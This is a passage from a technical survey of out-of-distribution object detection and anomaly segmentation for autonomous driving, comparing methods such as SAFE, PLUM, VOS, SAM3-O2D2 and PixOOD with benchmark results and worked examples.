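Every detection counts as ID or OoD according to the image it comes from. In *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, which introduces PLUM, Lee, Park and Kang (2026) ran a Faster R-CNN on the driving half of the benchmark. They kept detections with a confidence above 0.40, the value that gave the best balance of precision and recall on ID data. This left 206,339 ID detections, 2,382 OoD detections from MS-COCO and 1,312 from OpenImages.

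The benchmark has several flaws, and the one that matters for the results below is that the driving scenes and the OoD photographs come from different sources. A scoring method can therefore do well by distinguishing the two kinds of picture instead of the objects in the boxes.

### SAFE: a small network trained on sensitive layers

*SAFE* (Wilson, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) looks for the layers of a detector that respond most strongly to unfamiliar input. It focuses on the backbone, the layers that extract features from the image, and selects layers that combine two common components.

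One component is a residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, so two noticeably different images tend to keep different features. Without this property, a network can map a mattress and a car to nearly the same feature, and no later score can separate them.

The other is batch normalisation, which subtracts a mean from each activation and divides by a standard deviation, both computed from training data. If an activation has a training mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, a typical value of 2.5 becomes 1, but a value of 6 becomes 8. Unfamiliar input can therefore produce abnormally large activations, which SAFE checks for before later layers can turn them into a confident wrong answer.

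ResNet-50, a widely used backbone, has four layers that combine the two components. For each detected box, SAFE crops the feature maps of these four layers, reduces each crop to a vector and joins the four vectors into one. A small three-layer network then turns the result into a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for unfamiliar boxes.

This small network needs examples of both familiar and unfamiliar boxes, but the developer has only ID data. Wilson and colleagues made substitutes by altering the training images:

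1. Run the frozen detector on a training image and record its boxes.
2. Compute, for every pixel, the direction of change that would increase the detector's training loss, and shift each pixel by a fixed amount ε in that direction.
3. Extract the features inside the same boxes from the original and the altered image.
4. Train the small network to tell the two sets of features apart.

If ε is too small, the two sets are nearly identical and the network learns little, while too large a value destroys the content of the image. Values between 4 and 8 worked well on all the dataset pairs tested with ResNet-50.

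With BDD100K as the ID data, SAFE had an FPR95 of 32.6% on MS-COCO and 16.0% on OpenImages, compared with 47.3% and 44.5% for nearest neighbours. The results were mixed with PASCAL-VOC as the ID data, where SAFE had a lower FPR95 on MS-COCO than the energy score but also a lower AUROC (80.3% against 83.7%).

The choice of layers mattered more when the OoD data was OpenImages than when it was MS-COCO. With PASCAL-VOC as the ID data, the four layers gave an FPR95 of 20.1% on OpenImages, compared with 26.7% for all 60 convolutional layers and an average of 66.1% for random sets of 16 other layers. On MS-COCO, the four layers did only slightly better than all 60, with 47.4% against 48.6%.

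Chen and colleagues object that the features of SAFE's altered images are too uniform, so the small network may not generalise when ID and OoD objects look very different. The benchmark results offer little support for this objection, since SAFE does best with BDD100K, whose driving scenes look least like the OoD photographs.

Lee and colleagues raise a more serious problem. For each detection, they placed a box of the same size elsewhere in the same image, where it overlapped no detection. A score based on the objects themselves should be at chance on these background boxes, with an AUROC of 50%. With BDD100K as the ID data, SAFE's AUROC was about 43 points away from 50%, so its score largely separated the ID and OoD image sources even on patches that held no detected object. They also replaced the PASCAL-VOC detections with detections of the same classes in MS-COCO images, so that ID and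 OoD boxes came from the same collection. SAFE's AUROC fell by 28.4 points.

The training procedure may explain this. It alters the whole image, so the small network learns to recognise a change that is not specific to any object. On the road, the same camera records the mattress and the parked cars, so differences between photo collections cannot help to tell them apart. SAFE's benchmark results therefore probably overstate how well it would flag the mattress.

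### PLUM: distance to the trained classes inside the box

PLUM (Pooled, Leveled, Unit-norm Mahalanobis) trains no additional network. Lee and colleagues combine the Mahalanobis distance with Müller and Hein's unit-length scaling and apply both to the last stage of the backbone.

For a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone, PLUM starts from the output of the last backbone stage, a grid with 2,048 numbers in each cell. It crops this grid to the box, resamples the crop to 7 by 7 cells and averages the 49 cells:

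φ = (1/49) × (sum of the 49 cell vectors).

The averaging discards the object's position within the box, which is useful because detectors rarely place a box exactly. PLUM then scales the result to unit length, z = φ / ‖φ‖.

To establish what normal features look like, the developer runs the frozen detector on training images and groups the features by predicted class. The mean of each group is μ_c. This step uses no human labels, so the means include the occasional misclassified object. The spread of the features around their means gives a covariance matrix Σ₀.

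With 2,048 dimensions, Σ₀ has about 2.1 million distinct entries, and small errors in them can become large when the matrix is inverted. PLUM therefore blends it with a simple matrix that has the same value m everywhere on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere:

Σ = (1 − ρ) Σ₀ + ρ m I.

Here I is the identity matrix, m is the average variance in Σ₀, and a standard formula gives the weight ρ from the same training detections. The score of a new box is the negative Mahalanobis distance from z to the nearest class mean among all trained classes, so it does not depend on the detector's label for the box.

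Finally, PLUM adjusts the score for box area and ranks it among the scores of ID boxes of similar size that match it in whether they touch the image border. In one of the paper's examples, a detector trained on PASCAL-VOC labels a giraffe as a horse with a confidence of 0.96. The giraffe's PLUM value is 0.002, meaning that only about 0.2% of comparable ID boxes score as low, while a real horse has a value of 0.92.

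The detector has already computed the backbone features, so PLUM needs no second pass through the network. The table gives the percentages that Lee and colleagues report with BDD100K as the ID data.

| Score | FPR95, MS-COCO | AUROC, MS-COCO | FPR95, OpenImages | AUROC, OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 80.77 | 75.85 | 79.04 | 77.10 |
| ODIN | 62.80 | 74.43 | 59.45 | 76.20 |
| Energy | 60.03 | 77.47 | 55.95 | 79.23 |
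| Gram matrices | 60.93 | 74.93 | 77.55 | 59.38 |
| Mahalanobis | 56.97 | 88.09 | 59.45 | 87.06 |
| Nearest neighbours | 42.53 | 90.11 | 39.41 | 90.83 |
| ViM | 45.80 | 90.44 | 46.95 | 90.66 |
| SAFE | 23.85 | 92.02 | 13.95 | 95.28 |
| VOS (retrains the detector) | 45.88 | 86.50 | 37.00 | 88.73 |
| PLUM | 24.35 | 95.07 | 13.87 | 97.51 |

The Gram score compares correlations between activations with those seen in training, and ViM combines the logits with the part of the feature outside the main directions of the training data. SAFE's results are better here than in its original paper because Lee and colleagues reran its published network on their own set of detections.

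On this driving data, the distance scores all have a higher AUROC than MSP, ODIN and energy. PLUM has the highest AUROC in both comparisons, but its FPR95 is practically the same as SAFE's. Part of PLUM's result comes from the ranking by box size and border contact. Without the adjustment and ranking, the same distance has an AUROC of 93.5% and an FPR95 of 39.6% on MS-COCO, and 95.2% and 38.0% on OpenImages. With the choice of feature alone, PLUM would thus match or beat SAFE on AUROC but not on FPR95.

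PLUM's advantage over SAFE is clearer in the background check. With BDD100K as the ID data, PLUM's AUROC on background boxes stayed within 6 points of 50%, so it relies much less on the kind of picture than SAFE does. It did worse with PASCAL-VOC and OpenImages, with an AUROC of 73.5%. PLUM also tolerates badly placed boxes. When Lee and colleagues randomly shifted the edges of every box, PLUM lost at most 0.6 points of AUROC, while the ordinary Mahalanobis score on BDD100K lost more than 15.

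PLUM also works on Deformable DETR, a transformer detector, where it uses the final output box to crop the backbone features. On BDD100K it reached an AUROC of 93.0% with MS-COCO and 95.8% with OpenImages, ahead of SAFE both times.

### Why the last backbone stage works best

Lee and colleagues tested their choice of layer by computing the same distance at each stage of Faster R-CNN. The AUROC figures below are averages over the two OoD sets and include the ranking by size and border contact.

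| Layer | Part of the detector | PASCAL-VOC | BDD100K |
|---|---|---|---|
| res2 | Backbone | 86.8% | 89.6% |
| res3 | Backbone | 88.4% | 92.3% |
| res4 | Backbone | 89.7% | 94.9% |
| res5 | Backbone, last stage | 93.0% | 96.3% |
| Feature pyramid | Built for the trained classes | 82.3% | not measured |
| fc1 | Box head | 60.2% | 88.2% |
| fc2 | Box head | 65.0% | 86.6% |
| Logits | Class outputs | 76.9% | 84.1% |

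Separation improves at every stage of the backbone and drops immediately in the layers after it, the feature pyramid (which combines feature maps of different resolutions) and the box head. On BDD100K, FPR95 falls from 51.6% at res2 to 19.1% at res5, then rises to 62.0% at fc1. Deformable DETR shows the same drop. With PASCAL-VOC as the ID data, its AUROC is 92.9% in the backbone and 48.8%, about chance, in the decoder that produces the final queries.

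The rise occurs because early layers respond to local patterns such as edges and textures, while later layers combine these patterns into descriptions of whole objects. A mattress has edges much like those of a car, but the descriptions of the two objects differ more.

To explain the drop, Lee and colleagues define a "task boundary", the point where the layers built only for the trained classes begin. These layers are trained to separate cars from trucks and pedestrians, and all of them from the background. The training doesn't require them to preserve whatever distinguishes a mattress from a car. Some of that information may survive past the boundary, and a classifier trained on those layers might find it. But a distance adds up deviations in every direction, so a difference confined to a few directions is obscured by the ordinary variation in the rest.

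The experiment casts doubt on some earlier comparisons. Du and colleagues applied the Mahalanobis score to the detector's classification branch, and with PASCAL-VOC as the ID data it failed to flag 96% of the OoD detections. This made the method look nearly useless for detectors, but much of the problem was where they applied it. Ranking also matters. On PASCAL-VOC, moving the unranked distance from fc2 to res5 adds 15.7 points of AUROC, ranking alone adds 6.5, and the two together add 34.5. Without ranking, the logits outperform res5 on that dataset. On BDD100K, res5 is the best layer of Faster R-CNN with or without ranking.

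A good layer does not help when an unknown object closely resembles a trained class. PASCAL-VOC has a horse class but no zebra class. PLUM flags some zebras that the detector labels as horses, including large ones that a single threshold for all boxes would accept. But Lee and colleagues also show a zebra that looks much like a horse and passes with or without the ranking, because its feature lies close to the horse mean and PLUM measures only that closeness. In traffic, a golf cart could pass as a car in the same way. That mistake might do little harm if the planner predicts that the cart will move like a slow car, but the score does not measure whether a resemblance is dangerous.

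## Retraining the detector or consulting another model

A monitor on a frozen detector can't distinguish a mattress from a car if the detector maps both to nearly the same feature. The developer can then retrain the detector, or run a second model with much broader training and compare its output with the detector's. Retraining adds little or no computation in the vehicle but can make the detector worse at finding cars and pedestrians. A second model leaves the detector unchanged but usually takes extra time on every frame.

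### VOS: training on artificial outliers

An ordinary detector never receives an example labelled "unknown" during training. VOS (virtual outlier synthesis), which Du and colleagues released with the standard benchmark, supplies such examples without any new pictures. It generates them as features, in four steps that repeat throughout training:

1. Fit the classes. Keep the features of 1,000 recent training objects per class, taken from the layer just before the class outputs. Compute a mean μ_k for each class k and one covariance matrix Σ for all classes, as for the Mahalanobis score. Treat each class as a normal distribution with this mean and covariance.
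2. Draw outliers. Draw 10,000 random points from each class's distribution and keep only the least likely one.
3. Compute energies. Pass each outlier through the last layer to get its logits, as for a real box. The energy is E = −log(w₁e^f₁ + … + w_K e^f_K). The weights w are learned, because some classes are much more common than others.
4. Train the separation. A small network φ converts the energy into a number, and p = 1/(1 + e^φ(E)) is the estimated probability that the box is ID. Add −log p for each real object and −log(1 − p) for each outlier to the detector's usual losses.

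The least likely draw is the one with the largest Mahalanobis distance from its class mean. In 1,000 dimensions, a typical draw lies about 31.6 standard deviations from the mean, and the most extreme of 10,000 draws lies at about 34. Outliers chosen this way therefore sit just outside the class, and the detector learns more from them because they are hard to separate from real objects.

In the fourth step, if φ leaves the energy unchanged and an outlier has the same energy as the mattress, −3.39, then p is 0.97 and the outlier adds 3.42 to the loss. A real car with the same energy would add only 0.03. Training therefore raises the energy of outliers while keeping the energy of real objects low. In the vehicle, p is the box's score.

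On BDD100K, VOS lowered FPR95 by 16 points with MS-COCO and 19 with OpenImages, compared with the plain energy score. The detector's mean average precision (mAP), which measures how well it finds and labels the classes it was trained on, was practically unchanged at 31.3%.

Du and colleagues also compared the artificial outliers of VOS with outliers from other sources, using PASCAL-VOC as the ID data and MS-COCO as the OoD data. The artificial outliers gave an AUROC of 88.7%, nearly as high as the 90.2% from real photographs of unfamiliar objects. Candidate boxes from the background of the training images gave between 63.5% and 77.3%.

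VOS is hard to recommend on these results, because SAFE and PLUM do better on the driving half of the benchmark without retraining the detector. VOS also doesn't help with objects the detector ignores, because its outliers pass only through the class outputs. They affect how the detector classifies a box but not whether it proposes one.

### Tighter classes and outliers from video

*Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) describes SIREN, which trains the detector without generating outliers. It scales each box's feature to unit length, which places it on a sphere, and training gathers the features of each class into one compact cluster. SIREN models each cluster with a von Mises-Fisher distribution, whose density at a feature r is proportional to e^(κ μᵀr), where μ is the mean direction of the class and κ measures how tightly the features surround it. With κ = 10, the density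 at 60 degrees from the mean is about 1/150 of its peak. The feature of an unfamiliar object should fall between the clusters, where a distance score can flag it.

*RUNA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports results for SIREN and VOS on a Faster R-CNN trained on BDD100K. SIREN had a lower FPR95 than VOS with MS-COCO (39.5% against 44.1%) but a higher one with OpenImages (37.2% against 35.6%), so neither is clearly better.

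*Unknown-Aware Object Detection* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022) takes its outliers from driving videos, which show many unlabelled things such as billboards, traffic cones and street lights. For each labelled object, say a car, the paper's method, STUD, examines candidate boxes in nearby frames. It discards those with very low or very high energy, which are probably trained classes or plain background, then averages the features of the rest, with weights that grow exponentially with their squared distance from the car's feature. If two candidates have squared distances of 1 and 3, their weights are 0.12 and 0.88. The average serves as the outlier in an energy loss like that of VOS.

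STUD lowered FPR95 on BDD100K by 10.88% compared with the best earlier method. Its outliers come from real scenes, but they represent objects that are common at the roadside. The recordings may not include rare hazards, such as a mattress in the lane.

### Fine-tuning on look-alikes

He, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in YOLO-based Object Detection Models*, train the detector to place no box on objects that resemble its trained classes but don't belong to them. They asked a language model, DeepSeek-R1, to choose categories of such objects from the photo collection Caltech 256, and checked the choices by hand. They then collected about 2,000 images and used another detector to remove any that showed a trained class.

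He et al. took a YOLOv10 detector trained on BDD100K and trained it for 20 more rounds on its original data together with new images of objects that closely resemble the ones it detects. They treated everything in the new images as background. They expected that a detector that learned not to box these look-alikes would also not box less similar objects.

They tested this on two new image sets, which they assembled after finding labelling errors in the standard benchmark. One set shows objects that resemble the detector's training classes, and the other shows very different objects. Every detection in either set counts as false. The table gives the number of detections with and without a nearest-neighbour filter that rejects unfamiliar boxes.

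| Test images | Original detector | Original with filter | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alikes | 708 | 297 | 145 | 78 |
| Very different things | 641 | 290 | 136 | 83 |

Fine-tuning alone removed 79% of the false detections, and fine-tuning with the filter removed 88%. mAP fell by about one percentage point. The fine-tuned detector runs as fast as the original, and the filter adds 0.30 milliseconds. Fine-tuning and the filter partly remove the same mistakes, since the filter rejects 58% of the original detector's false detections on look-alikes but only 46% of those that remain after fine-tuning.

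In an extended version of the study, He and colleagues examined how similar the look-alikes should be to the classes the detector was trained on. The original detector made 770 false detections on look-alikes, with an mAP of 26.3%. Training on the categories closest in meaning to those classes reduced false detections to 143 and mAP to 24.6%, while training on more distant categories reduced them to 226 and 25.2%. Closer look-alikes thus suppress more false boxes but also some correct ones. The method also reduced false detections on look-alike images for other detector designs, from 2,576 to 394 for a Faster R-CNN and from 3,145 to 967 for the transformer detector RT-DETR.

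### A suppressed box may hide an obstacle

By this count, the ideal detector would report nothing on any of the test images. Reporting nothing is the right aim when a box lies on an empty patch of road. He and colleagues mention that a falsely detected pedestrian can trigger the emergency brake, and removing such a box removes that danger.

But many unfamiliar objects are solid. In the extended study, He and colleagues fine-tuned the detector on 100 images of horses, which it had often reported as pedestrians. On 900 other horse images, the number of reported pedestrians fell from over 1,000 to about 300. The label "pedestrian" was wrong each time, but a vehicle should stop for a horse too. If the detector drops the box without replacing it, the horse is missing from the list of objects sent to the planner, and the road appears clear.

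The same could happen with the mattress. If fine-tuning lowers the confidence of the false "car" detection from 0.62 to 0.20, the box disappears and the mattress goes from being a confused object to an ignored one. This reduces the number of false detections but puts the vehicle in more danger.

A monitor that runs after the detector can withdraw an object's label but keep its box, so the planner still knows where the object is. If fine-tuning makes the detector drop the box, that location is lost. Fine-tuning therefore suits vehicles in which another sensor, such as LiDAR, independently detects obstacles. It could do more harm than good in a vehicle that relies only on the list of objects detected by the camera.

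### Synthetic objects as an extra class

Ilyas and colleagues train in the opposite direction, so that the detector boxes unfamiliar objects and assigns them to one additional class. Their method, SynOE-OD, paints such objects into real street images:

1. ChatGPT lists 90 kinds of object that would be unusual in a street, such as household items and animals.
2. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, paints one of them over a labelled object or onto a free part of the road.
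3. Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects named in a text prompt, checks the result. If it finds the new object, it supplies a tighter box. If the generator has painted another car instead of the requested penguin, the method restores the original image. If there is no object at all, it discards the box.
4. The developer fine-tunes a detector on the altered images, with all the inserted objects in the extra class.

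The check in the third step matters because the generator often fails. It painted another car over a car 1,307 times, and restoring those regions raised the average precision for cars from 51.0% to 54.7%.

The table repeats the counts given earlier for a detector trained only on known classes and adds those for VOS and SynOE-OD. All three used the driving dataset NuImages.

| Test set | Unknown objects | Ordinary detector: found / false boxes | VOS: found / false boxes | SynOE-OD: found / false boxes |
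|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle | 557 | 142 / 144 | 16 / 17 | 474 / 471 |
| LostAndFound | 1,928 | 553 / 3,932 | 334 / 921 | 1,245 / 2,565 |
| RoadAnomaly | 731 | 445 / 6,772 | 291 / 2,359 | 419 / 1,222 |

On RoadObstacle, SynOE-OD found 85.2% of the unknown objects and VOS found 2.9%. SynOE-OD did better because its synthetic objects are in the image itself, so the detector learns to propose boxes for them as well as to classify them. However, half of its boxes on RoadObstacle and two thirds of those on LostAndFound matched no unknown object, and a vehicle that braked for every false box would be unusable.

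Adding the extra class lowers mAP on the trained classes by about two points. Average precision falls by 3.5 points for bicycles, 3.2 for trailers and 1.2 for cars. Ilyas and colleagues attribute most of the loss to rare classes whose objects the generator painted over. Buses are also rare, but the generator never replaced one, and their average precision falls by only 0.7 points. Leaving objects of the other rare classes in place would probably avoid part of the loss, which matters most for cyclists. Using a quarter as many synthetic objects also reduced the drop in mAP to 0.4 points, though average precision on RoadObstacle was 46.4% instead of 48.7%.

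In VOS, Du and colleagues had tried an extra class for the outliers, but it worsened FPR95 on BDD100K from 44.3% to 53.0%. The results are compatible because the outliers in VOS are artificial features, which have no position or appearance from which a detector could learn to find objects.

### Comparing a box with the names of the classes

The other option is to leave the detector unchanged and use a model with broader training to check the detector's label for a box. Several methods use CLIP, which has an image network and a text network trained together to produce similar vectors for matching pictures and captions.

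RUNA, by Zhang and colleagues, computes one CLIP vector from the picture inside the box and another from the whole image, then combines them because the surroundings can help when the crop alone is ambiguous. It compares the result with the text vector for each trained class and uses the highest similarity as the score. The mattress should have low similarity to "car" and every other class.

Zhang and colleagues first tried adding up the similarities, which failed on PASCAL-VOC because CLIP's values differ little between matches and mismatches. Suppose a real car has a similarity of 0.28 with "car" and 0.20 with each of nine other classes, while the mattress has 0.21 with all ten. The sums are 2.08 and 2.10, so the mattress would rank as more familiar. The maxima are 0.28 and 0.21, which correctly rank the car as more familiar.

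CLIP was trained mostly on pictures of whole scenes, but street objects are often small or half hidden, so RUNA fine-tunes one layer of CLIP's image encoder using ten labelled boxes per class. With BDD100K as the ID data, its AUROC was 93.9% with MS-COCO as the OOD data and 96.8% with OpenImages. The AUROCs reported for PLUM, which needs no second model, are slightly higher, but RUNA's FPR95 was lower.

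UNI-OOD, a later method of the same kind, uses two identical pairs of CLIP networks, one for the object and one for its background. *SAM3-O2D2* (Görnhardt, Bartels and Fingscheidt, 2026) reports that UNI-OOD improves on RUNA but still needs a few labelled examples for each new ID dataset.

### Repainting the object or detecting it again

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Objects through Class-Conditioned Inpainting* (Nguyen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents RONIN, which uses an image generator to test the detector's label. RONIN erases the object inside the box and has Stable Diffusion paint an object of the predicted class in its place. The new picture should resemble the old one if the detector has labelled a real car as "car", but if it has labelled the mattress as "car", a car appears where the mattress was. RONIN uses CLIP to compare each pair among the original object, the painted object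 and the class name, and combines the three similarities into a score.

SAM3-O2D2 replaces the generator with SAM3, a model that finds all objects matching a text prompt. It works in three steps:

1. For each distinct class in the detector's list, prompt SAM3 with the class name. On the mattress street, the prompts are "car" and "pedestrian".
2. Match each of the detector's boxes with SAM3's boxes for the same class, requiring an intersection over union of at least 0.2.
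3. Accept the detection as ID if a matching SAM3 box has a confidence above the threshold. Otherwise raise an alarm.

SAM3 should confirm the four parked cars and find no car where the mattress is. The table gives results with BDD100K as the ID data. Values for different detectors are not directly comparable, and the tests of the last two methods used only 200 BDD100K images and 400 from each OoD collection.

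| Method | Detector | FPR95, MS-COCO | FPR95, OpenImages | Extra time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RUNA | Faster R-CNN | 16.9% | 10.0% | not reported |
| RONIN, 20 painting steps | Deformable DETR | 26.0% | 23.3% | more than 0.48 s |
| SAM3-O2D2 | Deformable DETR | 4.6% | 5.0% | 0.1 s |

Görnhardt and colleagues measured the times on an A100, a data-centre processor. In its fastest setting, with five painting steps, RONIN took 0.48 seconds, during which a vehicle at 50 km/h travels 6.7 metres. SAM3-O2D2 took a fifth of that time. Processing the image takes about 63 milliseconds and two class prompts take another 49, so checking the street scene with the mattress would take about 112 milliseconds on top of the detector's own time.

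SAM3-O2D2 also handles small objects and badly placed boxes better than RONIN. On small objects, with PASCAL-VOC as the ID data and MS-COCO as the OoD data, its AUROC was 90.8%, compared with 51.1% for RONIN, which is close to chance. Randomly shifting the detector's boxes made almost no difference to SAM3-O2D2 but raised RONIN's FPR95 by up to 6.8 points.

Crowded streets pose two difficulties that the standard benchmark does not test. The first is matching. Görnhardt and colleagues point out that ID and OoD objects never share an image in the benchmark, so a loose match cannot do harm there. It can do harm on the road, where both kinds of object can appear together. Two boxes of equal size that overlap by a third of their width have an intersection over union of 0.2. If the mattress lies partly in front of a parked car, SAM3's box for that car could confirm the mattress's false "car" label.

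The second issue is the number of prompts. Most of the benchmark's OoD images produced detections of one class or none, while a street often shows cars, pedestrians, traffic lights and signs together. To limit the time, Görnhardt and colleagues suggest checking only the three classes with the lowest average confidence and accepting the rest. But suppose the detector reports four real cars with a confidence of 0.90 each and mistakes a mattress for a car with a confidence of 0.62. The average for the car class is then 0.84, and if three other classes have lower averages, the mattress is accepted unchecked.

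### ALOOD: text descriptions for LiDAR boxes

CLIP has no network for laser points, so Kösel, Schreiber and colleagues (2026) use only its text network in *ALOOD*. For each labelled object in the training scans, they write a sentence such as "This object is a pedestrian", often with its position, size and orientation. They then train a small add-on to a frozen LiDAR detector, CenterPoint, so that each object's feature resembles the text vector of its sentence.

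In the vehicle, ALOOD compares each box's feature vector with stored text vectors for the trained classes. It multiplies the highest similarity by the feature vector's length, because unfamiliar objects tend to have shorter vectors. The text vectors are computed in advance, so the vehicle does not need to run CLIP. Kösel and colleagues do not report a running time, but the add-on has only a few small layers.

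ALOOD was tested on the driving dataset nuScenes, with nine classes left out of training to serve as unknown objects. On one version of CenterPoint, its FPR95 was 37.3%, practically the same as the 37.0% of an earlier method that trains on artificially resized objects. On another version, ALOOD's FPR95 was 38.8%, compared with 66.7% for the earlier method.

The text seems to contribute less than the method's design suggests. With the detector's features alone, the text comparison had an FPR95 of 46.2%, slightly worse than the 44.6% for maximum softmax probability. Most of the improvement came from adding the box's position, size and orientation to those features. LiDAR measures these directly, and a mattress that the detector reports as a car is noticeably flatter than a real car.

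### What "unknown" means when the second model's training is broad

CLIP, Stable Diffusion and SAM3 were trained on very large collections of images, which probably include mattresses and most of the things in MS-COCO and OpenImages. These objects are unknown to the detector but not to the second model. SAM3-O2D2's low FPR95 therefore shows that SAM3 can tell an elephant from a cow, but it is weaker evidence that SAM3-O2D2 can detect an object that is new to both models.

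Class prompting depends less on this than it may appear, because SAM3 only has to find no car where the mattress is, without recognising the mattress itself. This could also work for an object SAM3 has never encountered. Testing it would require objects missing from SAM3's training data, which are hard to identify because the data collections are so large.

Synthetic outliers make it easy to test whether a detector only recognises objects from its training. Ilyas and colleagues found that 20 of their 90 kinds of object also occurred in the test sets. When they retrained a detector without those 20, average precision fell by at most 1.5 points. Removing 20 other kinds lowered it by less than one point. The detector was evidently doing more than recognising objects from its training, although Stable Diffusion and the pretrained detector had already been trained on many other images.

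For a planner, "unknown" can still usefully mean "outside the detector's class list", because planning depends on whether the label "car" is reliable. The second model needs a prompt to look for an object such as a mattress, and Ilyas and colleagues object that nobody can list every possible obstacle in advance. Broad training also leaves room for improvement, since fine-tuning Grounding DINO on the synthetic objects raised its average precision from 48.3% to 54.3% on RoadObstacle and from 19.5% to 29.3% on RoadAnomaly.

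Conversely, some objects are familiar to the detector but difficult for the second model. In the test with PASCAL-VOC and MS-COCO, SAM3-O2D2's FPR95 was 6.5% for brightly lit objects and 10.8% for dark ones. A detector trained on night scenes may correctly report a parked car that SAM3 misses, and the monitor would then raise a false alarm.

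## Finding obstacles that the detector did not box

Box scores, including ALOOD's for LiDAR, cannot flag a mattress that the detector did not box. Anomaly segmentation instead gives every pixel or laser point its own score. Researchers usually call an object an anomaly if its class is missing from the training data. Unlike with the box scores above, a high anomaly score means that a pixel or point is unfamiliar.

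### From class probabilities to an anomaly map

A semantic segmentation network computes class probabilities for every pixel. The simplest anomaly score is one minus the pixel's maximum softmax probability, and the scores of all pixels form an anomaly map. A pixel in the middle of a parked car with a probability of 0.97 for "car" scores 0.03, while a pixel on the mattress with 0.40 for "car" and 0.35 for "road" scores 0.60.

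*Efficacy of Pixel-Level OOD Detection for Semantic Segmentation* (2019) adapted several image-level scores to single pixels. The best scores for images were not necessarily the best for pixels, so rankings from image classification are a poor guide here.

This kind of score also explains the false alarms along object outlines mentioned earlier. The features behind a pixel at the edge of a parked car summarise a patch that contains both car and road, so the network might compute 0.50 for "car" and 0.45 for "road". The pixel then scores 0.50, not far below the mattress, although the only uncertainty is where the car ends. Pixel methods also tend to produce scattered fragments instead of whole objects, which Mu, Chen and Xu (2026), in *LARAD*, attribute to these methods' reliance on local texture.

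### PixOOD: comparing each patch with every class

PixOOD is a widely used pixel method that needs no examples of anomalies. It relies on DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network whose weights stay fixed. de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, describe how it scores an image:

1. Divide the image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and compute a feature z for each patch.
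2. Use a small network to compute a logit f_c(z) for each class c. Developers usually train it on the 19 classes of Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes.
3. For each class, find the distance d from z to the nearest of 1,000 prototypes, which are typical features from the training patches of that class.
4. Compute a likelihood ratio r, which measures how much better the pair (f_c, d) fits the familiar patches of class c than a reference distribution for unfamiliar ones.
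5. Look up F_c(r), the share of familiar patches of class c whose ratio is no higher than r.

The anomaly score of the patch is

s = 1 − max over c of F_c(r).

A patch on the mattress may have a high logit for "car" and still lie far from all 1,000 car prototypes. If only 0.5% of car patches have a ratio that low, F is 0.005 for "car". If F is 0.01 for "road" and lower for every other class, the patch scores 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. A patch on a real car might have an F of 0.40 and score 0.60. F is a rank, so half of all car patches have an F below 0.5. A score of 0.60 is therefore ordinary, and only scores close to 1 are unusual.

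A likelihood ratio is the best test for separating two distributions if both are known. PixOOD can estimate the distribution of familiar patches from data, but it has to assume one for unfamiliar patches, because nobody knows in advance which objects will end up on the road.

Patches on object outlines are still difficult to score. *SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026), which is not connected to the earlier SAFE, trains a related method only on patches where one label covers more than 90% of the area, a rule it takes from PixOOD. A patch that is half car and half road therefore doesn't resemble the training data for either class and can score as unfamiliar.

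### Scoring whole masks

Mask2Former and similar networks instead output a fixed number of masks, often 100. Each mask i has a list of class probabilities c_i(k) for the whole mask and a map m_i(x) that gives the probability that pixel x belongs to it. The network therefore classifies each object once, using evidence from all of it, and predicts its outline separately.

Mask2Anomaly, as Yan and Elger (2026), in *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving*, explain, combines the two parts before it takes the maximum. For each class, it multiplies the class probability of every mask by the mask's value at the pixel and adds up the products. This total is the claim of class k on pixel x:

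claim_k(x) = c₁(k) m₁(x) + c₂(k) m₂(x) + …

The anomaly score is one minus the pixel's highest score for any known class. Another method, RbA ("rejected by all"), flags a pixel when its scores for all known classes are low. A simple version of that idea subtracts the sum of those scores from one. The table compares the two calculations on invented values.

| Pixel | Claim of "car" | Claim of "road" | 1 − highest claim | 1 − sum of claims |
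|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside a parked car | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| On the car's outline | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.03 |
| On the mattress | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

Summing the class scores makes the car's outline as familiar as the rest of the car, because the car and road scores there add up to a high total. The mattress still stands out because its car and road scores are both low. The sum would be useless with an ordinary per-pixel softmax, whose probabilities add up to one at every pixel, including those on the mattress.

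Methods that use only the highest class score at each pixel need another way to reduce high anomaly scores along object outlines. Maskomaly, which uses a trained Mask2Former without changing it, lowers a pixel's anomaly score wherever a mask with a confident known class covers it, then smooths the boundaries. It also raises the score where any of four particular masks respond, because Maskomaly reports that these four tend to respond to unusual objects. The masks would probably have to be chosen again for a newly trained network.

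Yan and Elger add a check for objects on the road. They take the outline of the road mask, fill it in, and treat every gap in the original mask as a possible obstacle. Parked cars and pedestrians also leave gaps, so the method uses CLIP to compare each gap with the names of the 19 known classes and dismisses it if CLIP's confidence in one of them exceeds 0.8. The mattress should leave a gap and match none of the names.

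Like box scores, mask methods can miss an unknown object when the network confidently assigns it to a known class. If the network draws a mask around a mattress on the road and labels it "car" with a probability of 0.95, the anomaly score is low. Mask methods also miss the mattress if the road mask covers it.

A developer can also combine pixel scores with masks from a separate model. Delić and colleagues use SAM3 to divide the image into segments, then average the scores within each segment. They also prompt SAM3 for "road", "sidewalk", "terrain", "vegetation" and "sky", and set the score to its minimum wherever SAM3 finds one of these classes. On one set of small road obstacles, averaging raised PixOOD's average precision from 40.6% to 66.5%, and suppressing the five background classes raised it further to 73.1%.

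On the same images, the two steps raised SAFe's own average precision from 60.4% to 81.3%, but catching 95% of the obstacle pixels now meant flagging 11.0% of the normal ones instead of 2.5%. One possible reason is that SAM3's "road" mask sometimes covers a small obstacle and erases its score. The complete method also takes 7.7 seconds per image, during which a vehicle at 50 km/h travels 107 metres, so it is suited to searching recordings but too slow to use while driving.

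### What the camera benchmarks count as an anomaly

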